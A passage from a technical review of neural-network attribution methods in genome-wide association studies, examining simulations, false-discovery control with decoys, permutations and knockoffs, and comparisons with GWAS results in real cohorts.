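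A SNP counts as a correct result if it affects height, but also if it is merely correlated with a causal neighbour or if both the SNP and height vary with ancestry. With a precision of 0.92, the share of top-ranked real SNPs that affect height may therefore be below 92%.

Decoys may also miss some false positives. Reynolds and Pan shuffled whole blocks of SNPs together, so decoys within a block keep their correlations with one another but have none with real SNPs. A real SNP with no association can still score highly as a suppressor, by removing noise from a real neighbour. No decoy can do this, so counting decoys underestimates this kind of error. Another bias makes the estimate too cautious, because there are as many decoys as real SNPs, but some real SNPs are associated with height, which leaves fewer real SNPs than decoys that can reach the top by chance.

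Reynolds and Pan mention knockoffs, which keep the correlations with real SNPs, as a better but more demanding control. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2026) instead calculates p-values for the attributions.

### Stability over ten networks

For the third test, Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks on the same people, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. For each SNP, they divided the standard deviation of its ten scores by their mean. The median ratio was 0.38 for saliency and about 0.45 for the other methods. SmoothGrad raised it to 0.41 for saliency and lowered it to about 0.43 for the others. The methods ranked in the same order when the networks had two or four hidden layers.

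The order reverses if the spread is not divided by the mean. The legend of a supplementary table gives a raw spread of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for saliency and 0.4 to 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the others, and describes saliency as the most variable method. This is probably because saliency scores are larger. The other methods multiply the gradient by the distance from the baseline, a distance that is zero for many people. The relative spread is therefore the fairer comparison between methods, but neither figure shows whether the same SNPs stay at the top. The median covers all the SNPs, most of which do not matter to a researcher who looks only at the highest scores.

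Reynolds and Pan suggest that true associations should not depend on the training run. But all ten networks learned from the same people, so a chance pattern in that sample could give the same unassociated SNP a high score every time. Training each network on different people would test for this.

They combined recall, precision and stability into one score using their geometric mean. Saliency scored highest at 0.66, followed by the other methods with SmoothGrad at 0.64 and without it at 0.53. Saliency's small lead depends on the weight given to each measure. Its precision was higher, but the other methods with SmoothGrad had slightly better recall because they found more recessive SNPs. Recall also gives equal weight to all four types of effect. For a trait with only additive effects, it would have been the same for every method.

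### Associations without causes or neighbours

Reynolds and Pan describe the planted SNPs as having known causal effects, but they generated these SNPs from height, whereas in nature genotype influences height. For a single weak effect, both directions produce nearly the same association, so the test can still show whether a network and an attribution method recover associations. It cannot show whether they distinguish causes from other associated features, because none of the planted SNPs is a cause.

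The planted SNPs also have no LD with the real ones, so they don't share attribution with correlated neighbours as real causal SNPs often do. Recall would therefore probably be lower for real causal variants of the same strength. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their simulated SNPs may not capture LD.

### Ten causal SNPs among 10,000

Researchers can also plant causes by generating the trait from the genotypes. For a master's thesis at McGill University, *Deep learning for Genome-Wide Association Studies*, Sharma (2021) simulated 10,000 people with 10,000 SNPs, ten of which had additive effects on the trait. The genotypes had no local LD, but the people differed in ancestry, which also influenced the trait. The networks therefore received three measures of ancestry as additional inputs.

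The thesis compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. The best networks ranked five to nine of the ten causal SNPs in the top ten for a trait that people either have or do not have, and seven to ten for a continuous trait. A random ranking would almost never place even one there. Untrained networks found none, which confirms that the results came from what the networks had learned.

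Sharma also checked whether the scores ranked the causal SNPs by effect size, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the yes-or-no trait, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients reached 0.76 to 0.90. For the continuous trait, they reached at least 0.78 in three datasets but only 0.44 in the fourth. More accurate networks ranked the causal SNPs better for the yes-or-no trait, but accuracy had almost no relation to ranking for the continuous one.

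These conditions were favourable because the best networks explained 68% to 79% of the variance in the continuous trait, partly by using the ancestry measures, and only ten SNPs carried the genetic signal. All the effects were additive, so the simulations could not show whether a network has an advantage over conventional regression.

In another experiment, Sharma trained networks to predict a continuous trait and a yes-or-no trait at once. Five causal SNPs affected both traits, and each trait had five more of its own. Some SNPs that affected only the continuous trait then got high scores for the yes-or-no trait. In one dataset, the rank correlation was 0.07 for the yes-or-no trait and 0.96 for the continuous trait. The two predictions used the same hidden layers, so what the network learned for one trait could affect its output for the other. Giving each trait its own later layers raised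 the yes-or-no trait's correlation to 0.69. A deeper network of this kind reached 0.96 and no longer gave high scores to the wrong SNPs in that dataset. These false positives came from the network's design and would have occurred even without suppressors or LD.

### How much data a network needs to learn epistasis

In *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics*, Bell, Cheveralls and colleagues (2025) at the company Arcadia Science measured when a network predicts better than linear regression. They simulated 1,000 to one million individuals, with 16 to 6,326 genome positions affecting the traits. The traits ranged from purely additive to mostly epistatic and had almost no noise, and the genotypes had no LD.

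How much epistasis the network learned depended on the ratio of individuals to possible pairs of positions, of which there are $m(m-1)/2$ for $m$ positions. Below a ratio of about 20%, the network learned only the additive effects and predicted about as well as linear regression. It began to learn epistasis at about 20%, and learned most of it only when there were more individuals than pairs. For 10,000 individuals, the 20% rule gives a limit of about 320 positions. For the 264,000 people in the height study's training set, it gives about 1,600, far fewer than the number of SNPs in that study.

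Bell and colleagues then added positions with no effect. With 10,000 individuals and 100 causal positions, the network still beat linear regression when there were 500 positions in total, but not when there were 750. Selecting positions beforehand with a Lasso regression extended the advantage to about 1,000 positions, but no longer helped with more than 5,000. This kind of selection keeps positions that have an effect of their own, so it would discard both features in a pure interaction such as $Y = X_1X_2$.

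About a fifth of the planted epistatic SNPs ranked in the height network's top 1%, although the 20% rule implies that the network should not have learned any epistasis. Bell and colleagues tested whether epistasis improved prediction of the whole trait. Reynolds and Pan tested whether individual SNPs ranked high, and some of their 50 pairs had strong associations with height. The results are compatible because a network can learn a few strong pairs without capturing most of the epistasis in a trait. The 20% rule is therefore a guide to prediction, not a lower limit for finding a single interaction. Bell and colleagues expect real data to require even larger samples because of greater noise and measurement error.

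Testing for interactions between genes instead of SNPs reduces the number of pairs. In the simulations of *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* (2022), networks that combined all the SNPs in each gene detected interactions between genes more accurately than the reference methods, and their accuracy improved with more training data. When only a small proportion of SNPs were causal, the networks did about as well as simpler methods that represent each gene by its top SNP. The largest simulation had 100 genes, or 4,950 pairs.

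### When LD looks like epistasis

In real genotypes, a causal variant missing from the dataset can look like an interaction between two measured SNPs, a problem that none of these simulations contain. Suppose the variant occurs only on chromosomes that carry the rarer letter at both SNPs. The combination of the two letters then predicts the trait better than the sum of their separate effects, so a network would learn an interaction even though the variant's effect is additive.

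Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested this by simulating traits from the real genotypes of 125,000 people in UK Biobank, with their natural LD. They trained two kinds of network on these data. One could learn interactions, while the other had no nonlinear steps and so could only add up effects. The table shows the nonlinear network's gain in prediction as a percentage of a standard additive score's performance.

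| Simulated trait | Advantage of the nonlinear network |
|---|---|
| Interactions only | 10.9% |
| Additive effects only, all causal SNPs in the data | 3.7% |
| Additive effects only, some causal SNPs missing | 1.6% |
| The same, after a correction for LD | 0.2% |

The nonlinear network did better even when the trait had no interactions and the dataset included every causal SNP. Kelemen and colleagues think the network used LD to estimate the additive effects more accurately from neighbouring SNPs. Better prediction by a nonlinear network is therefore not enough to prove epistasis. Their correction multiplies each genotype by an effect estimate that already accounts for LD. It removed nearly all the false advantage in the test with missing SNPs. With the correction, the advantage for traits based on real interactions was still 9.5%.

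Kelemen and colleagues measured prediction, not attributions, but the same problem could affect attribution scores. If two neighbouring SNPs get high scores and only their combination predicts the trait, they may interact, or they may together mark a missing variant. The planted pairs in the height study had no LD with other SNPs, so the study's recall for epistatic SNPs does not show how often this problem would occur. A more realistic test would generate the trait from real genotypes, remove some causal SNPs before training, and check which of the remaining SNPs the attributions select.

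Kelemen and colleagues also applied their networks to real traits from UK Biobank. With genetic data alone, the nonlinear networks explained a median of 6.9% more variance than the linear ones, but they reached only 93% of the performance of standard additive scores. Interactions therefore seem to add little to predicting these traits, whereas a quarter of the SNPs that Reynolds and Pan planted were epistatic.

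## Turning attributions into tests with controlled error rates

A GWAS can attach a p-value to every SNP because statisticians know the distribution of the test statistic when a SNP has no association. Nobody has derived such a distribution for deep network attributions in general. A SNP's attribution score depends on the sample, the other SNPs, the architecture, the baseline and the network's random initialization. An analyst who reports the 100 highest scores therefore cannot tell from the scores alone how many SNPs would have ranked that high by chance.

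Some researchers use the scores only to choose SNPs for a conventional test. Others compare the scores with those from networks trained on shuffled labels, or with the scores of fake features. They aim to control either the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of reporting at least one false positive, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported features. The methods test different null hypotheses, so they differ in what counts as a false positive.

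### Choosing SNPs with a network and testing them conventionally

Mieth, Rozier and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCOMBI*, leave the final decision to an ordinary association test. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to distinguish people with a disease from controls.
2. Score every SNP by layer-wise relevance propagation, average the scores over all people, smooth them over neighbouring SNPs and keep the $k$ highest.
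3. Run a chi-square test on each of these $k$ SNPs and set the p-value of every other SNP to 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output score and passes it back one layer at a time. If unit $s$ has activation $a_s$ and sends it to unit $t$ with weight $w_{st}$, its contribution is $z_{st} = a_s w_{st}$. The relevance $R_t$ of unit $t$ is divided among the units that feed it:

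$$R_s = \sum_t \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{st}^{+}}{\sum_{s'} z_{s't}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{st}^{-}}{\sum_{s'} z_{s't}^{-}}\right) R_t$$

The plus and minus signs select the positive and negative contributions. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of +3, +1 and −2. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the settings used for the real data, the three inputs get relevances of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which add up to the unit's relevance of 1.

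Choosing and testing SNPs on the same people would normally make the p-values too small, because the network tends to select SNPs that happen to be associated with the disease in that sample. Mieth and colleagues correct for this with a permutation procedure. They repeatedly shuffle the disease labels, rerun the whole workflow and record the smallest p-value from each run. They then use a low quantile of these minima as the threshold. With 1,000 runs and an error rate of 5%, for example, the threshold would be the 50th smallest value. Each run repeats the selection of SNPs, so the threshold accounts for the bias from selection. But shuffling also removes any real associations, so the procedure directly calibrates the error rate only for a disease with no associated SNPs.

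The last step tests the same null hypothesis as a GWAS, that the SNP has no marginal association with the disease. The network can change which SNPs get tested, but it cannot make a SNP significant through an interaction.

### Results of DeepCOMBI

Mieth and colleagues simulated datasets by taking real genotypes from 300 people and placing 20 neighbouring SNPs from chromosome 1 among 10,000 SNPs from chromosome 2. One of the 20 determined the probability of disease, and the other 19 were associated with disease only through LD. In 1,000 such datasets, the network classified 74% of people correctly on average, compared with 59% for the linear classifier in COMBI, an earlier version of the method. At every error level, DeepCOMBI found more of the 20 SNPs than COMBI, ordinary p-values or the relevance scores alone.

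These simulations are a poor guide to ordinary diseases. According to the published formula, people with the median genotype at the causal SNP had a 50% chance of disease, and one more copy of the rarer letter raised it to 99.8%. The simulated disease also had no interactions, so the network's advantage cannot have come from detecting them. It may have come from the smoothing, which favours groups of correlated SNPs over isolated chance hits. In one example, DeepCOMBI discarded a chance peak that had passed the conventional threshold.

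The real data came from a 2007 study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which covered 500,000 SNPs in about 2,000 cases of each of seven diseases and 3,000 shared controls. Mieth and colleagues compared DeepCOMBI with a conventional p-value threshold of $10^{-5}$ and counted a hit as replicated if a later GWAS published by 2020 had reported the SNP or a correlated neighbour.

| Method | Significant SNPs | Replicated | Not replicated |
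|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test, p < 10⁻⁵ | 68 | 33 (49%) | 35 |
| COMBI | 53 | 31 (58%) | 22 |
| DeepCOMBI | 39 | 31 (79%) | 8 |

The threshold of $10^{-5}$ is lenient. Among 500,000 SNPs with no association, about five would pass it by chance, or about 35 across seven diseases. Mieth and colleagues set DeepCOMBI's thresholds to allow the same expected number of false positives, so its hits need not meet the usual genome-wide standard of $p < 5 \times 10^{-8}$ either, and only 14 of the 39 do.

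DeepCOMBI was mainly useful for removing hits. Of the 31 conventional hits it kept, 25 were replicated, compared with only 8 of the 37 it dropped. It also added eight SNPs that had just missed the conventional threshold, with p-values between 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Later studies replicated six of them. Mieth and colleagues present the other two, one for hypertension and one for type 1 diabetes, as new discoveries because nearby genes have plausible links to these diseases.

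It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the network. To save computation, Mieth and colleagues trained it only on SNPs with a p-value below 0.01 and treated each chromosome separately. This ruled out interactions between chromosomes and interactions between SNPs without marginal associations. About 230 SNPs per chromosome would pass the 0.01 filter by chance, and DeepCOMBI then kept up to 200, so the network had few or no SNPs to remove on the shorter chromosomes. Still, DeepCOMBI had a significantly lower share of unreplicated hits (p = 0.04) than COMBI, which also smooths its scores and uses a permutation threshold.

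Mieth and colleagues acknowledge that DeepCOMBI doesn't correct for relatedness or population structure. Shuffling the labels removes any link between ancestry and disease, so the threshold set from the shuffled data doesn't control false hits caused by that link.

### A null distribution from shuffled labels

The 2025 version of *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* assigns p-values to the attributions themselves. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues used Estonian Biobank data on 290,522 SNPs from 1,814 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 7,325 controls with a similar distribution of age, sex and body-mass index.

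They trained ten networks with different random seeds. Each had two hidden layers and about 84 million parameters, far more than the number of people. To limit overfitting, they hid a random 99% of the SNPs from the network at each training step. They then calculated integrated gradients for the cases, took absolute values, divided each person's scores by their sum and averaged over people. This gives a score $A_{aj}$ for SNP $j$ in network $a$.

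To reduce the influence of a single unusual network, Yelmen and colleagues combined the $m = 10$ scores into an adjusted score:

$$\text{adjusted score}_j = w_j\,\mu_j, \qquad \mu_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m} A_{aj}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\text{networks with } A_{aj} > \theta}{m}$$

A SNP becomes a candidate if its adjusted score exceeds the cutoff $\theta$. A SNP with an average score of $1.5\,\theta$ fails if it passes the cutoff in six of the ten networks, because its adjusted score is $0.9\,\theta$. If it passes in seven, its adjusted score is $1.05\,\theta$ and it becomes a candidate. The study used a strict cutoff at the top 0.01% of scores, or about 30 SNPs, and a relaxed one at the top 0.05%, or about 145.

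A full permutation test would require retraining all ten networks many times, which was too expensive. Instead, Yelmen and colleagues trained ten networks once on shuffled disease labels and pooled their scores. In the upper tail, the scores roughly followed a half-normal distribution, the shape that results from taking absolute values of normal noise around zero. They then simulated the null distribution in four steps:

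1. Draw ten sets of 290,522 scores from the fitted half-normal distribution.
2. Reorder each set so that the SNPs have the same ranks as in one of the ten real networks.
3. Calculate the adjusted scores.
4. Repeat this 100 times and pool all the results.

The p-value of a SNP is the share of these roughly 29 million null scores that exceed its own score. The ten real networks learned from the same people and tend to agree even on chance patterns. The reordering gives the simulated networks the same amount of agreement, so agreement alone cannot make a SNP significant.

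The p-value depends heavily on the half-normal shape. Each person's scores add up to 1, so the average score is 1/290,522, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, in both real and shuffled data. The fitted half-normal distribution has almost the same average, 3.35 × 10⁻⁶. In effect, the test checks whether the highest real scores are larger than a half-normal distribution with that average would produce. Associations can cause such large scores, but so can anything else that spreads the scores unevenly over SNPs. Yelmen and colleagues could partly guard against this by checking the shape of the tail in the shuffled networks. Saliency scores fit the half-normal shape less well, which is one reason they used integrated gradients.

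The null hypothesis is also less specific than in a GWAS. It assumes a network trained on labels unrelated to any SNP, and all SNPs share one null distribution. A small p-value means that a SNP's score would be unusual in such a network. The test does not strictly show whether that SNP is associated with the disease, since other SNPs may have real associations that affect its score.

### Simulated traits in the Estonian genotypes

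Yelmen and colleagues tested the method on diseases simulated from the same people's genotypes. Each disease had 100 or 1,000 causal SNPs. A quarter were meant to be dominant and a quarter recessive, and the rest acted in pairs or groups of three. The noise had one, two or three times the variance of the genetic effects. At three times, heritability is 25%, close to estimates for schizophrenia from common SNPs. A detected block of SNPs counted as correct if it lay within 100,000 base pairs of a causal SNP.

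In most settings, integrated gradients produced fewer false positives than logistic regression, but also found fewer causal regions. A stricter cutoff alone could explain both differences. To show that the network is better, one would have to compare how many causal regions each method finds at the same number of false positives.

Both methods mainly found SNPs that acted in combinations, with no clear difference between the methods. Logistic regression could find these SNPs while testing one at a time because the simulated interactions were products of genotypes coded −1, 0 and 1. Each SNP in such a pair has a marginal effect that a GWAS can detect unless its partner's codes average close to zero, which is rare. If the partner's letter B has a frequency of 10%, for example, its average code is −0.8, so the SNP's marginal effect is 80% as strong as the interaction.

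The published formulas also explain why the dominant SNPs were hard to find. In them, a dominant SNP contributes its effect $\beta$ times the genotype code unless the code is −1. People with one copy of B have the code 0, so the SNP contributes nothing for them and affects only people with two copies. This is the formula for a recessive SNP. If the software follows these formulas, the simulations contained no dominant effects.

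### The schizophrenia cohort

In the real data, the strict cutoff gave one region and the relaxed cutoff gave seven. The strongest signal was on chromosome 11, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ or less. Earlier studies had linked the region to bipolar disorder, which shares many genetic influences with schizophrenia. The other six regions had p-values from 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Those six are weak evidence even under the method's own null model. With 290,522 SNPs, about ten would reach a p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ or lower in an average simulation without associations, and all seven regions together contained only 14 detected SNPs. About one SNP would score at least as high as the second-strongest region in such a simulation. Only the signal on chromosome 11 clearly stands out, and Yelmen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no stable correction for multiple testing.

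They then ran two conventional analyses on the same people, one with logistic regression and one with REGENIE, a program that accounts for relatedness and ancestry. Neither found a significant SNP. Across the genome, the attributions correlated highly with the negative logarithm of the GWAS p-values, but none of the network's top regions were among the top GWAS regions, even at more lenient thresholds.

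Yelmen and colleagues suggest that nonlinear effects could explain why the top regions differ. The network may have found SNPs that a linear test missed because their effects depend on other SNPs or do not increase steadily with the number of allele copies. They also note that many genes near the detected SNPs have known links to psychiatric disorders or the brain.

Alternatively, both top lists may consist mostly of noise. A cohort of this size has little power to detect the individual SNPs behind schizophrenia. Suppose each copy of a letter with a frequency of 30% raises the odds of the disease by 10%, a fairly strong effect for a common variant. The SNP's expected chi-square is about 6, but it needs about 27 to be significant after correction for 290,522 tests. Thousands of SNPs without any association would exceed 6 by chance. The lack of significant GWAS hits would therefore be expected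 even if all the genetic effects were linear. Yelmen and colleagues note that a UK Biobank study with a similar number of cases also found none.

One objection to this explanation is that both analyses used the same people, so a chance association should raise a SNP in both rankings. This may be why the scores correlate across the genome, but two scores can correlate highly overall and still have different extremes. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.6, only about 8% of the top 0.05% in one are also in the top 0.05% of the other. With a correlation of 0.8, about 24% are. All seven regions could then easily fail to match by chance.

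Other differences between the methods could also reorder the top SNPs, even without nonlinear effects. Yelmen and colleagues used a baseline of zeros, which represents a person with one copy of each letter at every SNP. People who match the baseline at a SNP score zero there. For a given weight, the average score is therefore lowest when the SNP's two letters are equally common, because half of all people then have one copy of each. But a GWAS has the most power for these SNPs.

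Predictive performance gives no evidence for nonlinearity either. Logistic regression distinguished cases from controls slightly better than the networks did, although the test set of 150 cases and 150 controls was too small to detect a modest difference. In the simulations of Bell and colleagues, a network trained on 9,139 individuals would begin to learn epistasis only with about 300 positions or fewer, and this study had nearly a thousand times as many.

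The networks may still have learned something useful even if their top list is noisy, because a network can combine many weak signals into a useful prediction without identifying the strongest one. The mismatch with the GWAS is poor evidence for nonlinear effects, since noise is the simpler explanation for most of the seven regions. The signal on chromosome 11 is worth testing in another cohort. Researchers could also train the networks on separate halves of the sample and check whether the same regions appear both times, or test the top SNPs directly for recessive effects and interactions.

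### How knockoffs control false discoveries

Knockoffs provide a null comparison for each feature. Unlike decoys, they keep the correlations of the real features. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, give the standard definition. The knockoffs $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p$ of the features $X_1, \dots, X_p$ must have two properties:

- Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ variables unchanged.
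- The knockoffs contain no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain: $\tilde X \perp Y \mid X$.

An analyst meets the second condition by generating the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. The first is harder to meet because the analyst must know, or estimate well, how the features depend on one another.

The analyst then trains a model on the features and the knockoffs together and calculates an importance for each, $Z_j$ for the real feature and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff. The knockoff statistic compares them, for instance as

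$$W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde Z_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome once all the others are known, the training procedure has no basis for preferring it to its knockoff. $W_j$ is then equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with a statistic below $-t$ therefore estimates how many false discoveries have a statistic above $t$. For a chosen false discovery rate $q$, the threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

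$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1, \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q$$

Suppose 40 statistics are above $t$ and 3 are below $-t$. The ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, so the analyst can report the 40 features at a false discovery rate of 10%. With a fourth statistic below $-t$, the ratio would be 0.125 and the threshold would have to rise. The added 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee exact, and a version without it controls only a slightly modified error rate. But with the added 1, an analyst who chooses 10% must report at least ten features or none, because the ratio for fewer than ten is above 0.1 even when no statistics are negative. The method is therefore unsuitable at that rate for a trait with only a few detectable SNPs.

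The guarantee holds for any model and sample size if the knockoffs are valid, the importance measure treats each feature and its knockoff alike, and the observations are independent. A poor network reduces power (the share of true signals found) but does not increase the expected share of false discoveries. This is a major advantage over tests whose null distribution depends on the shape of the attributions.

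Strong LD limits how much a knockoff can differ from its original. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the first property requires each knockoff to have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own feature, if that correlation is the same for both. At a correlation of 0.99 between the features, the minimum rises to 0.98. A network can then use the knockoff almost as well as the real SNP, and $W_j$ stays close to zero. Testing blocks of correlated SNPs instead of single SNPs can lessen this problem.

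### Knockoffs inside neural networks

Lu and colleagues first gave the features and knockoffs to an ordinary network as separate inputs. The network often found few or none of the true signals. They then designed DeepPINK, which puts a small filter in front of the network for each feature. The filter adds the feature and its knockoff with weights $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$, which start equal and compete during training. The rest of the network sees only the sum. The importance scores are

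$$Z_j = z_j\,w_j, \qquad \tilde Z_j = \tilde z_j\,w_j, \qquad W_j = Z_j^2 - \tilde Z_j^2$$

where $w_j$ combines the weights along all paths from the filter to the output. Because the feature and its knockoff share $w_j$, the sign of $W_j$ depends only on which of them won the competition in the filter.

They tested this with 1,000 simulated observations and a target false discovery rate of 20%. In the nonlinear simulation, the outcome was half the cube of a weighted sum of ten features, plus noise. The table also includes DeepLIFT scores combined with knockoffs.

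| Number of features | Method | False discovery rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | DeepPINK | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 200 | Ordinary network | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | DeepLIFT | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | DeepPINK | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary network | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | DeepPINK | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | Ordinary network | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 3,000 | DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.44 |

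A standard attribution method with knockoffs added can thus control errors but miss most of the signals. Error control was also imperfect in some settings. DeepLIFT's false discovery rate reached 0.32 in the nonlinear simulation with 2,500 features, and the ordinary network's reached 0.29 in a linear simulation with 400. Lu and colleagues constructed the knockoffs from an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that estimate could have contributed to these rates.

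The simulations favoured DeepPINK because the features were normally distributed and the outcome always rose or fell steadily with each of the ten features. They do not show whether DeepPINK would find a pure interaction such as $Y = X_1X_2$. DeepPINK computes importance scores by multiplying the weights of successive layers and ignores the nonlinear steps between them, so positive and negative effects might cancel out.

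Kassani, Lu and colleagues applied the approach to human genetics in 2022, in *Deep neural networks with controlled variable selection for the identification of putative causal genetic variants*. The variants are "putative" because a knockoff discovery means only that a SNP is associated with the trait beyond what the other measured SNPs explain. If the causal variant is missing from the data, several neighbouring SNPs can meet this condition even though none of them affects the trait.

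Yelmen and colleagues considered using knockoffs in their schizophrenia study but decided against it. Knockoffs that do not match the real genotypes would bias the estimated error rate, and adding them would have greatly enlarged a network that already had 84 million parameters. They suggest that knockoffs would be better suited to networks with fewer parameters or to a smaller set of SNPs chosen beforehand.

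Even with a valid procedure, two analysts who use different knockoffs and training seeds can report different features. *GRIP2* (2026) therefore compares deep knockoff methods, including DeepPINK and SHAP scores combined with knockoffs, on the overlap between lists from repeated trials as well as on errors and power. It also averages importance scores over several seeds. The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so a low rate does not guarantee that any one list is mostly right.

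### Confidence intervals for SHAP and Bayesian scores

A confidence interval shows how precisely the data determine a feature's importance. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) derives intervals for a feature's average absolute and average squared SHAP values. These values are defined for the true regression $\mu_0(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome given the features, rather than for a trained network, which only approximates it.

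The obvious method is to train a model, calculate its SHAP values and average their squares. This carries errors in the model directly into the estimate, and with flexible models those errors usually shrink too slowly for a normal confidence interval to be valid. Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections. For the average squared SHAP value, each pair of people $(X, Y)$ and $(X', Y')$ contributes

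$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + 2\hat\phi(X)\big[\hat\psi(X, X') - \hat\phi(X)\big] + \hat\alpha(X')\big[Y' - \hat\mu(X')\big]$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated SHAP value and $\hat\psi$ is the same quantity calculated with only one other person as background. The second term corrects errors in the estimated SHAP values. The third corrects errors in the regression, using the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes multiplied by an estimated weight $\hat\alpha$. Small errors in any of the estimated parts then have almost no effect on the average.

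The average absolute value needs one more step because $|\phi|$ has a sharp corner at zero, where the correction does not work. The method replaces $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, which is also zero at $\phi = 0$ and almost equal to $|\phi|$ for larger values. As the sample grows, $\beta$ increases and the difference between the two functions disappears.

The theory is weakest when a feature has no importance, which is the case that matters most for discovery. The feature's SHAP value is then zero for everyone, and the usual normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues can still give a valid interval by setting a minimum for the estimated variance, but it may be wider than necessary. They leave general tests of whether a feature matters at all as an open problem, so their intervals are better suited to estimating how important a feature is than to testing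 whether it has any importance.

Genotypes would also violate one of the theory's assumptions. SHAP combines some of one person's features with the rest of another's, and every such combination must be possible in the population. If two SNPs always occur together, SHAP can create a combination that no person has. The simulations also had only five features, and applying the method to half a million SNPs would require approximations and a way to group SNPs in strong LD.

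In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020) use a Bayesian neural network whose last-layer weights are random, which gives a distribution of predictions instead of a single one. They regress these predictions on the features to get a distribution of effects, then measure how much the distribution of the other effects changes when one effect is set to zero. A feature's score, called RATE, is this change divided by the sum of the changes for all features. The scores add up to 1 even if no feature is associated with the outcome, so ranking features by RATE is not a test and has no error rate. The linear regression would also miss an exactly balanced interaction such as $Y = X_1X_2$.

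### What each method counts as a false discovery

The null hypotheses lead to opposite conclusions about some features. The table shows how each method would treat three kinds of SNP if it had unlimited data: a non-causal neighbour of a measured causal SNP, a pure suppressor, and a SNP that acts only through a balanced interaction.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Neighbour | Suppressor | Interaction |
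|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAS and DeepCOMBI | The SNP is independent of the trait | Correct discovery | False discovery | Not detectable |
| Shuffled labels, as in Yelmen and colleagues | No SNP is associated with the trait | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | No separate verdict |
| Knockoffs | The SNP is independent of the trait once all other SNPs are known | False discovery | Correct discovery | Correct discovery |
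| SHAP intervals | No test yet; zero means that the true regression does not use the SNP | Zero | Above zero | Above zero |

DeepCOMBI's final test enforces the SAP, apart from chance errors, because a suppressor with no marginal association should fail the test. Knockoffs do not, so in the diabetes example a knockoff analysis could correctly report the carbohydrate in a patient's breakfast, even though it has no marginal association with the disease. A knockoff false discovery rate of 10% therefore does not mean that 90% of the reported features are associated with the disease by themselves.

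Shuffling the labels does not protect against suppressors. A network trained on shuffled labels has no real signal to learn, so it has no noise to remove from it. In the network trained on the real labels, a suppressor can therefore score higher than the null distribution predicts and receive a small p-value.

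## Attributions and association results side by side in real cohorts

Most researchers who apply attribution methods to real genotypes check whether the scores agree with GWAS statistics, usually from the same people, instead of calculating an error rate. They can do this without knowing the true causes. But a chance pattern or an ancestry difference in the sample can raise a SNP in both rankings, so some of the agreement may come from the shared data.

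### Diabetes and blood sugar on chromosome 10

In an early comparison, *Deep interpretability for GWAS* (Sharma, Durand and colleagues, 2020) used UK Biobank data on diabetes (24,717 cases and 388,456 controls) and on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over several weeks (395,042 people). The networks received 336,814 SNPs, all from chromosome 10, and had two hidden layers and a penalty that pushes most of the first-layer weights towards zero. DeepLIFT scored the SNPs with the average genotype as the reference.

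Sharma and colleagues compared the results in a Miami plot, which shows GWAS significance above the horizontal axis and attribution scores below it, with SNPs in chromosome order. For both traits, the tallest peak was in the same place in both halves. The two tallest peaks matched for HbA1c, and some of the smaller peaks matched for diabetes.

They judged the match by eye and gave no numerical measure. Chromosome 10 also made the test easy, because it contains *TCF7L2*, the gene with the strongest known association between common variants and type 2 diabetes. A peak on such a plot covers many correlated SNPs, so two peaks can coincide even if the top-ranked SNPs differ between the network and the GWAS.

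The GWAS adjusted for age, sex and ten measures of ancestry, but the network received none of these. Age and sex are almost unrelated to genotypes on chromosome 10, so leaving them out mainly makes prediction noisier. Omitting ancestry is a bigger problem, because a peak that appears only in the DeepLIFT half could come from an ancestry difference that the GWAS regression removed. Sharma and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only people with genetic ancestry close to that of the white British participants, and planned to add the covariates later.

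Their conclusion that networks can uncover interactions that a normal GWAS would miss goes beyond these results, because they did not test any interaction in the real data and their simulated traits had only additive genetic effects. In those simulations, the ten highest-scoring SNPs included on average 64% to 70% of the ten causal SNPs, and two training runs on the same data found different numbers of them.

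### DeepGP and eight cardiometabolic diseases

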